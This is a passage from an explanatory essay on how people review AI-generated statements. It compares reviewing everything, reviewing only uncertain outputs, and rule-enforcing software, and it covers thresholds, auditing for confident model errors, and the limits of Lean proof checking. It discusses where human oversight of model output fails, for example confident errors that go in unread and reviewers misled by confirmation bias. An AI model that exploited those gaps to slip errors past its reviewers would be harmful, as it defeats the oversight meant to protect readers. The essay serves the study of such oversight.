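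In the August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how accurate fact-checking would be using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web access. They ran no new experiment and assumed that people would respond to the model's confidence as they had in 2024. They predict 86.4% accuracy for Sol alone, 83.0% if people always decide after seeing its estimate, and 86.7% if people decide only the uncertain cases, about 14% of the total.

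On these figures, giving people the last word on every statement would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points, while dividing the work would raise it by only 0.3. But the answer key was unreliable. Of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked, 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, so such a small gain doesn't show whether dividing the work helps or hurts. The estimate is also for members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

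### Review everything, review some, or set the rules

The case for reviewing everything is strongest when errors are serious and a source is available. A pharmacist who compares every dose with the drug reference will seldom overrule a correct figure, so she can keep improving the text even when the model is very accurate. Full review is also the only policy under which somebody looks at the model's confident errors. Most of the experiments that count against full review asked people to exercise judgement rather than compare a statement with a source. But few organisations will pay for thousands of these comparisons, and without them, full review easily becomes a quick read by someone who knows less than the model.

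Accepting confident proposals automatically can save time and reduce errors too. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 statements, of which 40 are wrong. It is confident about 800, including 8 of the wrong ones, and uncertain about 200, including the other 32. With the same reviewer as before (d = 0.5, f = 0.02), the results are:

| Policy | Statements reviewed | Errors published |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 40 |
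| Review everything | 1,000 | about 39 |
| Review only the uncertain statements | 200 | about 27 |

The reviewer does best when she reviews only the statements where errors are common. But the model's confidence can guide her to them only if the model is less confident where it is more often wrong. If 32 of the 40 errors were among the confident statements instead, reviewing only the uncertain ones would leave about 40 errors, most of them in statements nobody had checked.

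A more radical proposal is for people to write the rules and audit the results, and leave individual decisions to software. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes such a system for tasks like checking healthcare bills. An expert describes the field, a language model helps turn the description into roles and rules, and AI agents then propose actions. A separate program allows an action only if it breaks no rule, and logs every decision with the reason. If two agents share a $100,000 budget and propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000, the program can allow one and refuse the other, whereas agents acting independently might spend both amounts and exceed the budget.

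Sterling proves that the rules always hold, whatever the agents propose, but the program enforces a badly written rule as reliably as a good one. Rules also cover only what someone can state in advance. For example, a rule can require a source for every dissertation title, but it cannot determine whether GPT-4o gave the right title for Kalai's dissertation.

*AutoAnalysis* is a working example of this approach. Vaccaro and colleagues fixed the criteria in advance, AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They took full responsibility for the conclusions but called the checks a "sanity check". Even if they had found no mistakes in 30 papers, an error rate of almost 10% would have remained plausible.

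The three policies suit different kinds of statements, and one organisation could use all of them. An encyclopedia might review every claim about a living person, accept high-confidence proposals for the populations of towns, and let software enforce the format of dates. Its editors would still have the last word on which policy applies to which claims.

### Who sets the threshold?

Under partial review, someone has to decide how confident the model must be before a statement goes in unread. The formula gives a starting point if e is the probability that a single statement is wrong. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.02, review reduces the expected number of errors only when that probability is above 3.8%. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the threshold drops to about 0.4%.

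The choice is therefore a judgement about harm, which a software supplier shouldn't make alone. Suppliers have a commercial reason to automate as much as possible, and a manager with a backlog has a reason to do the same. A curator who expects blame for every error might instead send every statement to herself for review. The organisation that answers for the text is best placed to decide, after consulting its curators and the people errors would hurt. It should also let curators pull any statement out of the automatic group.

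A hospital can't simply rely on the model's stated confidence. Agarwal and colleagues used thousands of statements with known answers to adjust GPT-4o's estimates. The hospital would need to do the same with its own records, and repeat the work whenever it changed models or began using the model for a new kind of question.

### Finding errors that both would miss

Under partial review, the most dangerous statements are plausible errors that the model makes confidently. They go into the text unread, and a reviewer who did read them would probably approve them.

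Even long research may not expose the model's errors. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. They did no better than the others, with 73% correct against 74%.

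Auditors should therefore work out the answer from a source before they see the model's statement. They should sample randomly from both the statements that went in automatically and those that people reviewed, or the audit would miss the model's confident errors. If they don't have time to work out the answer first, seeing the case for both answers might help. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read GPT-3.5's arguments for each answer were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, though not overall.

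It also helps to choose auditors who know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed to its success. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones), so their blind spots probably overlapped only partly. But people who get advice from a model tend to ignore any overlap. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring suggested training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using. For a curator, such a tool might search records she never opens for evidence against a statement. It might be less accurate on its own than the best available model but more useful to her.

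### What a proof checker leaves to people

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) announced 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. The program hardly ever misses an error (d is close to 1) or rejects a correct step (f is close to 0), so a mathematician who overruled it on those steps would almost certainly be wrong. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and those results still need expert readers.

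The program confirms that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that it means what the manuscript claims in English. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be correct but differ from what its author intended. A theorem about every object with two properties is also correct, but empty, if no object has both.

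Someone who knows both the subject and the formal language therefore has to compare the formal statement, and each definition it depends on, with the intended claim. This is usually much less to read than the whole proof. A model could point out possible mismatches, though it might make the same error that produced them.

People must also judge whether a result matters. One of OpenAI's results gives a region in which the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, is never zero. Lean would also accept a correct proof for a smaller region than the one already known. To judge the result's importance, someone has to compare it with earlier work and consider whether the method could solve other problems. At one hour per manuscript, a mathematician would need about 18 working weeks to read the main statements of all 722, so people would still have to decide which to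 read first.
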